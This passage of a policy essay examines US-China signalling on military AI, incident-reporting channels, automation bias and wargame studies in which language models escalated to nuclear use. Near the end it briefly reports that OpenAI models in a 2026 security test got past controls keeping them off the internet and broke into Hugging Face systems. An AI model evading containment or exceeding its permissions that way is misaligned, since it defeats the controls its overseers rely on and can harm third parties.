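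A Chinese planner cannot tell which explanation is right and would probably assume the worst. Anthropic lost a lot by holding its position, which makes its commitment more believable. But its refusal cannot reassure Beijing about the Pentagon, because the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Then in March, the Chinese defence ministry warned against giving algorithms power over life and death.

No Chinese AI company has publicly refused a military request on similar grounds. Chinese law requires companies to support state intelligence work, so the lack of such disputes is not evidence that the PLA asks for less.

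### May and September 2026: one deal, two accounts

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May to start new talks on AI safety, but had announced few details by July. Some former American officials defended the talks as a way to learn about China. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the Beijing embassy, said they would show Washington where China was succeeding and failing. She argued that refusing to talk would keep the United States from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read her argument would have good reason to treat American questions about AI accidents as intelligence gathering.

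The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the commerce ministry as placing it under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. The American team proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

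After Xi's state visit, which ended on 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House also said the two countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China announced the same dialogue and channel but called the subject artificial intelligence (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)).

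The difference in names could later lead the two governments to disagree over whether a promise about super intelligence covers targeting software. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, while most researchers reserve it for systems that do not yet exist.

The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting also included a principle missing from the American outcomes on AI. According to War on the Rocks (2026), it holds that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should jointly prevent misuse. The article likens this principle to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the new wording is vaguer because it does not specify which systems it covers or which humans must control them. Beijing also worries that AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule, so "control" can mean control over what chatbots tell Chinese citizens.

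Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits any weapon. War on the Rocks points out that they have no enforcement or verification and classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce misreading. They require little of either side, and either can stop using them at any time. Beijing welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)).

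Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each government would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers. But each government would first have to require its own companies to report such break-ins. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separated accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI. Accidents are easier to report, because a government has little reason to call about an attack it has just launched. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the limit of what the two governments could agree on.

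A channel for AI incidents could still stop either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does little to show restraint in the use of weapons that work as intended.

### November 2026: a working group, a summit and a missing session

On 26 September China's foreign ministry also announced that the two countries would speed up work on a memorandum about crisis communication between their armed forces. Officials from both defence departments then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November as the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group.

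UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, summarising the South China Morning Post, calls the meeting the group's first, but the Chinese defence ministry called it the fourth, according to Global Times (2026). The ministry's count is more likely to be right, since the two militaries held a crisis communications working group as early as October 2020. The confusion may have started with UA.News' other description of the meeting as the first since the September announcement, which could be true even if there were three earlier ones.

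The Pentagon said the participants recognised the need for practical ways to communicate, but it gave no details of any agreement. The Chinese ministry spoke of avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither side mentioned AI in its published account. The two militaries also met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. That meeting again concerned ships and aircraft, and neither side publicly mentioned software.

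Trade and finance officials run the AI dialogue, and they are well placed to discuss chatbots and hacking by stray AI agents. Defence officials discuss crises, apparently without covering AI. Neither set of talks therefore seems to address software like Maven or drones that pick their own targets.

Past military channels have also failed when tension was highest. In August 2022 Beijing suspended several of them after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The two sides agreed to restore contact in November 2023, but UA.News describes use of the hotline since then as limited. A government that shows anger by withholding communication as a punishment loses the means of explaining itself when its rival is most likely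 to misread it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, but he described it in more than one way (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

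These versions would have different effects. A rule about any military decision would apply to weapons that both countries already have, such as ship defences that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a person would be too slow. A rule about starting major operations would change almost nothing, because no general would leave that decision to software. A drone that picked its own target mid-battle would break the first rule but not the second.

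The Chinese government did not publish any of Bessent's versions. In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but the account contains nothing on military use. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the leaders did not put the agreement in any other written statement after the talks. The declaration that Trump and Xi agreed to with Vladimir Putin on the same day affirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises talks on nuclear risks, but it does not mention AI (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)).

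This agreement is weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing. Only Washington has described it, in a television interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, so it gives Beijing no public commitment to break. Xi may well have agreed with what Bessent reported, since it resembles what Chinese diplomats have said for years, but Beijing can adopt whichever version suits it. TechRadar's *Trump et Xi Jinping s'accordent* points out that neither government has explained how the principle would work, who would check it or what counts as a major action.

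Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He meant it warmly, but the remark also shows how much their understanding depends on the two of them being in charge.

Both governments had confirmed that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place the following week, on 27 November, with preparations again under the trade consultations, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (roughly, "The China-US AI dialogue begins") in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In the same speech,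 he described the incident channel as something the two countries were still establishing. There appears to be no public report that the 27 November session took place or produced anything.

### How each side discounts the other's words

Promises of human control have often coincided with moves away from restraint. Five days after Xi left Washington in September, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese economist He Weiwen urged Washington to take concrete steps to address the friction it had introduced. The Chinese drone competition of 2018 followed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

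Leaders have sometimes undercut their own assurances within a single interview. Bessent said that the agreement on human control had nothing to do with competition, but he also said the United States "must stay ahead" and called Chinese models dangerous. Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China and then told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd reports. A Chinese listener could reasonably conclude that Washington will accept only limits that do not slow it down.

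Americans discount Chinese statements in much the same way. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI so it can decide and act faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under pressure would come to rely on AI without clear limits on which decisions humans must make. Americans who know the PLA's procurement notices and Chinese readers who know about Maven both have little reason to trust general phrases about human control.

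Washington and Beijing are right to give more weight to each other's weapons than to each other's words, although neither can tell from a purchase whether the buyer acted out of fear or ambition. Cancelling or delaying a military AI system to reassure the other side would help to distinguish these motives, but neither government is known to have done so.

The table sorts the main signals by Quek's types of cost, and lists as cheap talk those that carried almost none.

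| Signal | Type of cost | Could the other side check it? | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, updated 2023) | Instalment: a review for each new weapon | The text, but not the reviews | The Pentagon can waive or rewrite it |
| China's 2018 and 2021 papers and 2023 initiative | Cheap talk | No | Narrow definitions; the PLA kept buying AI |
| China's no-first-use pledge (1964) | Instalment, while China kept its warheads apart from its missiles | Partly, from its nuclear posture | New silos and launch on warning |
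| Political Declaration (2023) | Weak tied hands | No | China stayed out, and the nuclear line disappeared |
| UN votes and summit texts (2023–2026) | Cheap talk | The votes, but not later conduct | The United States reversed its position; China endorsed only one text |
| Lima statement on nuclear use (2024) | Weak tied hands: embarrassment if a breach leaked | No | It covers only the final decision |
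| Anthropic's refusal (2026) | Sunk: lost government business | Yes, the dispute was public | The company paid, and the Pentagon found other suppliers |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Small instalments: staff time and shared information | Yes, by whether the other side calls | Undefined triggers; no public result from November |
| Defence working group (November 2026) | Small instalments | Yes, by whether the other side answers | Beijing has cut off military contacts before |
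| Shenzhen understanding on military AI (November 2026) | Cheap talk | No | Only Washington described it, in several versions |

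## Does AI make a crisis more likely to escalate?

A week before Washington and Beijing announced their channel for AI incidents, CNN reported an incident in which such a channel might have been needed. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and officials discovered that the claim was false only shortly before the operation.

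Neither government wanted a fight over that ship. If the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would have seen an armed seizure without cause, while the Americans on board would have thought they were stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows because one side sees an act as more threatening than the other side intended.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

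The error began when an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it and aircraft were already in the air.

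The analyst had the first chance to catch the mistake, by comparing the chatbot's answer with the intelligence behind it. The second use of AI then made the mistake harder for anyone else to notice, because a claim in an official format looks like the work of a trained analyst and invites less doubt than a chatbot's answer. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. They began planning an operation based on this one.

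Officials caught the error at the last stage, when they looked at the document more closely, learned that AI had helped to produce it and found that the cargo was something else. Nobody has explained what prompted them to look. American forces may always review the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, in which case the safeguard worked, though late. But if they looked only because one officer happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through.

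CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, and NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN did not say where the ship was bound. No public evidence shows whether the Chinese government knew at the time. The sources are anonymous, and some may have wanted to discredit Hegseth's drive to spread AI through the armed forces. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A defence official later told The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to verifying intelligence rigorously, without confirming or denying the story.

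Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate both this incident and the strike on the school in Minab. Their letter relies on press accounts, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the letter does not independently establish either failure.

One of CNN's sources probably overstated the danger in saying that the false report "almost started a war". China did not retaliate with force after two earlier American intelligence errors. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks until an inspection in a Saudi port found nothing. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists, because the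 CIA had picked the wrong building. Beijing protested bitterly both times and suspended military talks after the bombing. China's navy is much stronger now, though, and an armed boarding during a war would have been riskier than a port inspection.

The two older cases also show that intelligence agencies can make such mistakes without AI, but in 2026 AI greatly reduced the work involved. A single analyst could combine several kinds of intelligence, reach a dramatic conclusion and produce a finished document with two requests to a chatbot. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that a source told CNN AI had invented false information elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and that some officials said its rapid adoption was pressuring analysts to work faster. There will be more such documents. In April 2026 the CIA said it had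 produced its first intelligence report without human involvement, and its deputy director expects "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic software within two years (Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026)).

### Less time to find a mistake

Checking reports takes time, and the main thing militaries want from AI is speed. If each hour of checking had an even chance of exposing a false report, one hour would expose half of all false reports and six hours about 98 per cent. A staff that cut its checking from six hours to one would let through 32 times as many false reports.

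More time can also change what leaders want to do. In October 1962 John Kennedy had six days between learning of the Soviet missiles in Cuba and announcing his response. Many of his advisers favoured an air strike at first, but by the end of the week he had chosen a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev a chance to back down. Kennedy could take those days partly because Moscow did not know he had found the missiles. If each side expects the other's software to detect everything quickly and recommend a response, neither can count on such a pause.

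A staff that uses AI to finish its analysis in ten minutes instead of five hours could spend the time it saved thinking. But both militaries describe the advantage of AI as acting before the enemy can, so they seem more likely to use that time to strike sooner. The haste over the ship was partly a choice. A cargo ship sailing at 15 knots covers about 670 kilometres a day, so unless it was close to port, American forces could have followed it while analysts checked the manifest.

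Escalation could be faster still if software chose the response as well as analysing the threat. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales. A five-second halt in one futures market helped to end the fall. Paul Scharre has used the episode to warn of a "flash war", in which two countries' automated systems exchange attacks before anyone can intervene. No outside authority could pause the fighting on both sides as an exchange can pause trading.

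Two moderate programs can together escalate a crisis. Suppose countries A and B each use software that answers every attack with a fixed multiple of the force used in that attack. The fighting grows if the product of the two multiples is greater than one.

| A's response | B's response | Combined growth per exchange | Size after ten exchanges (first attack = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.44 | 38 |
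| 1.2 times | 0.9 times | 1.08 | 2.2 |
| 1.2 times | 0.8 times | 0.96 | 0.7 |

In the second row, B has programmed its forces to hit back with less than they received, and the fighting still grows. B could not have known that a multiple of 0.9 was too high, because the safe level depended on A's secret settings. If each exchange took ten seconds, all ten would take less than two minutes.

This is a forecast, since there is no public evidence that either country has let software choose such responses except in narrow defensive systems, like the guns that shoot at missiles approaching a ship. People also escalate step by step and can misjudge a rival's limits as badly as a program can, but they usually have time to notice the mistake.

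### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias, the excessive trust in computers that Skitka and her colleagues found in their experiment, has also led to military deaths. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

Ten days later a false ballistic missile appeared on another Patriot unit's screens. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready and killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. Humans were involved at every stage, but they misunderstood what the machine would do.

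Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft in pictures and could then revise their answers after seeing a suggestion from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most.

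This matters for the Pentagon because Hegseth's strategy gives AI models to three million military and civilian staff, most of whom will know a little about them. It also fits what several sources told CNN, that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny (Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*). But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake. Officers' training might make them more careful, though working under orders and deadlines might make them less so.

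Asking more people to check a claim helps less than it seems to if they all rely on the same software. If three reviewers each miss one error in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same error once in a thousand cases. If they all ask the same chatbot and repeat its mistakes, that rises to one in ten. Their agreement may also make them more confident.

The same problem can appear across a whole military. When many units use the same few models, a flaw in one model can mislead all of them at once, and a commander who sees matching assessments from several headquarters may take them for separate confirmation. However, officials told CNN that different parts of the US government use different AI tools under different rules, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. That variety makes a single failure everywhere less likely, but it also means a reader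 cannot tell how carefully anyone checked a given document.

### Warnings and pauses that software misses

In a crisis, governments often communicate through what their forces do. A warship may fire across another ship's bow, or an army may stop for a day to give the other side a chance to negotiate. These signals work only if the recipient understands them, and even people misread them. In October 1962, American destroyers dropped small practice charges near a Soviet submarine to tell it to surface. Washington had explained the signal to Moscow, but the submarine's officers later said the explanation never reached them. By some accounts, the captain thought war had begun and wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

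Software could also misread or omit an adversary's signals. A program that classifies contacts as hostile or harmless may have no category for a warning shot, so it will probably count one as an attack. A model trained on records of wars in which most pauses in firing were for reloading might present a new pause to a commander as a forecast that the enemy is reloading. A chatbot that condenses fifty Chinese diplomatic notes into a page may leave out an unusual phrase that an experienced American official would recognise as an offer.

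An autonomous system can also send a signal that nobody intended. If an autonomous patrol boat turns towards a rival's ship to avoid a fishing net, the rival's captain may see a threat. Even after learning that the boat was acting alone, the captain cannot tell whether its owner programmed it to behave that way. A government could blame the software for something it had ordered, which makes honest explanations of accidents harder to believe.

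Using machines in place of crews can also make threats less credible. A state that sends a crewed ship into a disputed strait puts lives at risk, which gives its rival evidence of how much it cares about the dispute. Sending a drone puts no crew at risk, so it is weaker evidence. The rival may then test how far it can go, and the first state may have to do something more dangerous to convince it.

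### What happened in wargames with people

The security dilemma between the two countries is hard to study directly because crises are rare and their records are secret. Researchers therefore use wargames, in which players make decisions for governments or armed forces in an invented crisis.

RAND, an American research organisation, ran one of the first wargames about autonomous weapons, which Yuna Wong, John Yurchak, Robert Button and colleagues describe in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future Pacific confrontation in which the United States, China and their neighbours all widely used AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Some players also deliberately switched their forces to more autonomous settings to show resolve. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be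 worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm a conflict, and that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones.

The players' use of autonomy as a threat is a version of an old idea, that a driver in a game of chicken can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. But a rival cannot see a change in a drone's settings, so a force might become more dangerous without frightening its rival any more than before. RAND's finding also comes from a single game whose designers decided how the machines behaved, so it shows that such escalation is plausible but not how often it would happen.

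In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg gave national security professionals similar crises that differed in whether a rival shot down a drone or an aircraft with a crew. The players who lost a drone responded with more restraint, and a survey experiment supported the result. Lin-Greenberg calls the effect "remote-controlled restraint". Losing a machine creates less anger and less need for revenge than a death does, so leaders can choose not to retaliate.

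This design is stronger than RAND's because only the aircraft varied. The players were professionals, but a real president would also have faced news coverage, allies and grieving families. The drones in the study had human pilots on the ground. If a drone flew autonomously, a rival might be slower to believe that it had entered forbidden airspace by accident.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, used a wargame with 580 players to study a different danger, cyberattacks on nuclear command networks. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disrupt its rival's network, and whether its own network had the same kind of weakness. Teams that knew about their own weakness did not rush to use nuclear weapons before losing them, contrary to what many theorists had feared. The bigger danger came from teams that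 trusted their cyber weapon too much and attacked the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerable teams were also more inclined to automate their response or let lower commanders decide.

The study is about cyber weapons, so it applies to AI only indirectly. But it suggests that too much confidence in a tool may be worse than doubt, and AI that gives fluent, certain-sounding answers is likely to make people more confident.

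### What happened in wargames with language models

Since 2023 researchers have also run war games with language models as the players. This costs far less than assembling officials, so each game can be repeated many times. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi, Anka Reuel and colleagues had eight copies of a model each run an imaginary country for two weeks of simulated time. They tested five models in three scenarios, one neutral, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyber attack. Each country could choose among 27 actions, from negotiating to launching a nuclear strike.

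All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and some also built up their arms in the neutral setting. A few runs ended in nuclear attacks. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the extra training that teaches chatbots to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a nuclear strike on the grounds that its country had the weapons and might as well use them. No military would sensibly use that version in a headquarters, and companies have long since replaced the other four models. The study's numbers are therefore out of date, and its main contribution was the method.

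It also had no human players to compare with the models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) made that comparison. In a fictional US-China crisis, 214 national security experts played in teams, and OpenAI's models of the time simulated teams. The people and the models agreed on the broad approach, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed considerably with the wording of the scenario and the strategic instructions.

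The models were also poor at imitating people. Telling them that a team's players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths barely changed their decisions. The discussions they simulated among team members were unusually harmonious, with little of the argument that leads a real team to notice its mistakes. Planners who use a model to rehearse a crisis may therefore see a narrower range of behaviour than real leaders would show. This is a practical concern because Central Command reportedly used Claude to simulate battles during the war with Iran.

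*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues, tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. The models differed a lot in how readily they recommended force, and they often recommended less escalation when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. If an American staff asked one of these models to play China, the model might therefore escalate less than China would.

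In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, then sent a signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents that made some actions more severe than the model had chosen.

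The models played 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. In 20 of the games, at least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. All-out attacks on the other side's homeland were rare. No model ever gave way or withdrew, even when losing badly, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led to a counter-threat or attack than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline, which is troubling if AI makes real crises shorter.

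Payne's models reasoned about deception, reputation and their rivals' beliefs far better than the models of 2023 did, so simple incompetence does not explain the high rate of nuclear use. But the study does not show that such models would start a nuclear war if a government consulted them. They were playing leaders in a game with a winner, and a model that has learned from novels, films and strategy books may produce the drama that the role seems to call for. The models also faced no real consequences for losing a simulated city. Payne did not have people play the same game for comparison. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), a study of Cold War wargames with American officials, suggests that people are much more reluctant than the models to use nuclear weapons, even in a game.

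The results also depend on how the user sets up the model. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter repeated an earlier wargame design with two simple changes that needed no technical work on the models, and escalation fell substantially. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. A military could probably set up a model to give cautious advice, but a careless or hawkish staff could end up with an aggressive one, and a rival would have no way of knowing which it faced.

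These experiments test letting a model decide what the country should do, which neither government admits to planning. The chatbot in the ship incident had a much smaller role. It supplied a false fact without recommending a boarding, and the people who believed it drew a reasonable conclusion. A model could score perfectly on every test of restraint and still make that kind of error.

### How AI could calm a crisis

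Some technologies make it easier for leaders to hold back, and drones are the clearest example. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Donald Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying it might have killed about 150 people. He also said it would have made "a big, big difference" if an American had been on board.

The United States and China have had a similar pair of cases. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan, an island in southern China. The Chinese pilot died, the American aircraft made an emergency landing, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China returned it five days later. The cases differ in many ways, but no one was killed or detained in the second.

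Drones could also cause more incidents, because governments will send them where they would not risk a crew. For example, if crewed patrols led to two incidents a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of becoming a serious crisis, there would be a serious crisis every five years on average. If drones led to six incidents a year, each with a 3 per cent chance, serious crises would be slightly less frequent, at one every five and a half years. With ten drone incidents a year, there would be one about every three years. Lin-Greenberg's games measure how people respond to an incident, so they cannot be used to estimate how many incidents there will be.

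AI could also reduce human error. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but under pressure some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. A system that flagged the conflict between the crew's reports and its own data might have saved the airliner. Similarly, software that checked the Chinese ship's manifest against port records might have caught the false report before it went out.

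Better warning could help for the same reason. A government that can see its rival's forces staying in their bases has less reason to act on a rumour. AI can search far more satellite images than people can, which is most reassuring when it finds nothing suspicious. But searching more images will also turn up more activity that seems suspicious, and in a crisis staff will report this to their superiors more readily than they will report that all is quiet.

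Horowitz stresses that militaries want to keep control of their weapons, and this may also keep them from fielding the most dangerous systems. An autonomous weapon that might attack its own side is of little use to an army, and officers who have to fight beside it have more reason than any outside critic to insist on testing. This probably explains why both countries have kept people in charge of most attacks, even though the technology to carry out some attacks without them already exists.

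The argument is weaker for software that produces information. A chatbot's wrong answer may look like a right one until someone acts on it, whereas a missile that misses is an obvious failure. The Pentagon's formal review for autonomous weapons also doesn't cover an analyst's chatbot, because it is not a weapon. Hegseth's strategy treats delay as a bigger risk than imperfect AI. A source familiar with the military's policies told CNN that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

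### Which effect is stronger?

The evidence supports different answers for different kinds of crisis. In routine encounters between American and Chinese forces, where ships and aircraft shadow each other and neither side expects war, replacing crews with drones probably makes each incident less dangerous. Lin-Greenberg's experiment and the real cases both support this. Leaders also usually have days to find out what happened, which is the best protection against a false report.

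In a severe crisis, such as one over Taiwan, AI seems more likely to do harm. As with nuclear alarms, false warnings would be easier to believe and harder to check in time, and each side would worry that the other's forces could strike within minutes. AI might give better warning under those conditions too, but the safeguards that worked in the case of the Chinese ship would be weakest. None of the experiments measures the size of this effect. The models' nuclear strikes in simulated games are weak evidence. Automation bias, the Patriot accidents and the false report about the ship are stronger evidence because they involve people who trusted a machine while doing ordinary work.

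The risk of taking time to check may matter more than the quality of the software. American officials who took a second look at the intelligence about the ship risked, at worst, letting a suspicious cargo reach port. An officer who took the same time to check a warning that missiles were about to hit an aircraft carrier would risk thousands of lives. The officer might therefore act on the warning even while suspecting it was wrong.

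## What could make restraint more credible?

A government with only minutes to judge a warning has no time to work out whether its rival is trustworthy, so most proposals are meant to give it better evidence beforehand. The least demanding would have Washington and Beijing tell each other about accidents. The most demanding would have them store computer chips abroad as a deposit, or build weapons that cannot fire first. The less demanding measures are easier to agree on, but they are weaker evidence of restraint because a government with bad intentions could accept them too.

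### Notices about accidents

Lonergan, writing in War on the Rocks in November 2026, uses the Cold War to judge what confidence-building measures could do for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington used it to prevent miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notices in set formats, and in 2013 they extended the centers' work to cyber crises.

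The US-China channel for AI incidents has no such arrangements yet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The two governments also need to agree on what would trigger an alert. One narrow option is for each to notify the other whenever one of its systems, acting without orders, has entered the other's networks or come close to its forces. That would cover the cases most likely to look like attacks and leave out accidents at home, which neither government will want to report to a rival.

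During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing might have mistaken the break-in for an American attack. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’* cites the incident and suggests that the United States and China begin with incident reporting and tests for AI agents that exceed their permissions.

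Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), so that one government could tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says Chinese officials avoid talking to Americans until their top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. Giving duty officers standing permission to send a short standard notice would solve this, if Beijing were willing to delegate that much authority.

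The *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which China newsletter writer Bill Bishop wrote with an AI model, would put Bessent and He Lifeng in charge of a permanent dialogue covering nuclear command as well as finance. Both men have political influence, but neither commands the officers who would have to judge an alert within minutes. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking. Cold War operators had one because they tested the hotline every hour.

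A notice could protect secrets by including only the time, the network or place affected, a statement that nobody ordered the act, and advice on how to stop it. It would not need to name the model or explain the flaw.

The advice on stopping the intrusion matters most, because a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. Suppose officials think that one break-in in ten is deliberate. If every government claims an accident, the claim doesn't change that estimate. But suppose that nine in ten governments responsible for an accidental break-in also send the details needed to find and remove the intruder, while only one in ten attackers do, because they would lose their access. The chance that the break-in was deliberate then falls to about 1 per cent if the details arrive and rises to 50 per cent if they do not.

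Lonergan also lists the limits of such measures. A state can abandon them. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. Negotiating can become an end in itself. The measures are also unlikely to deter a state that wants to attack, although a sudden change in a rival's usual practice gives early warning.

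She still prefers them to arms control for AI, partly because great powers are reluctant to limit a fast-changing technology whose military value is uncertain. The Cold War hotline linked governments that controlled their own missiles, but private companies own most of the leading AI models, so a government may learn of an incident late or from the press.

### Rules of the road for drones

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, little more than two weeks after Richard Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong, a North Vietnamese harbour that Soviet ships were using. The agreement banned dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, set up ways to announce naval movements, and provided for regular meetings, but it did not take any ships out of service. Two hostile powers could therefore agree on how to operate their ships despite their wider disagreements.

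*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on this model. Its great advantage is that outsiders can see what a machine does even though they cannot see its code. For example, the rules might require an uncrewed boat to stay 500 metres from the other side's warships and to hold fire unless fired on. A captain could check the distance by radar. This avoids the intrusive inspections that push AI into Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. The agreement could also make owners responsible for a machine's behaviour whatever its cause, so that nobody gained by blaming the program.

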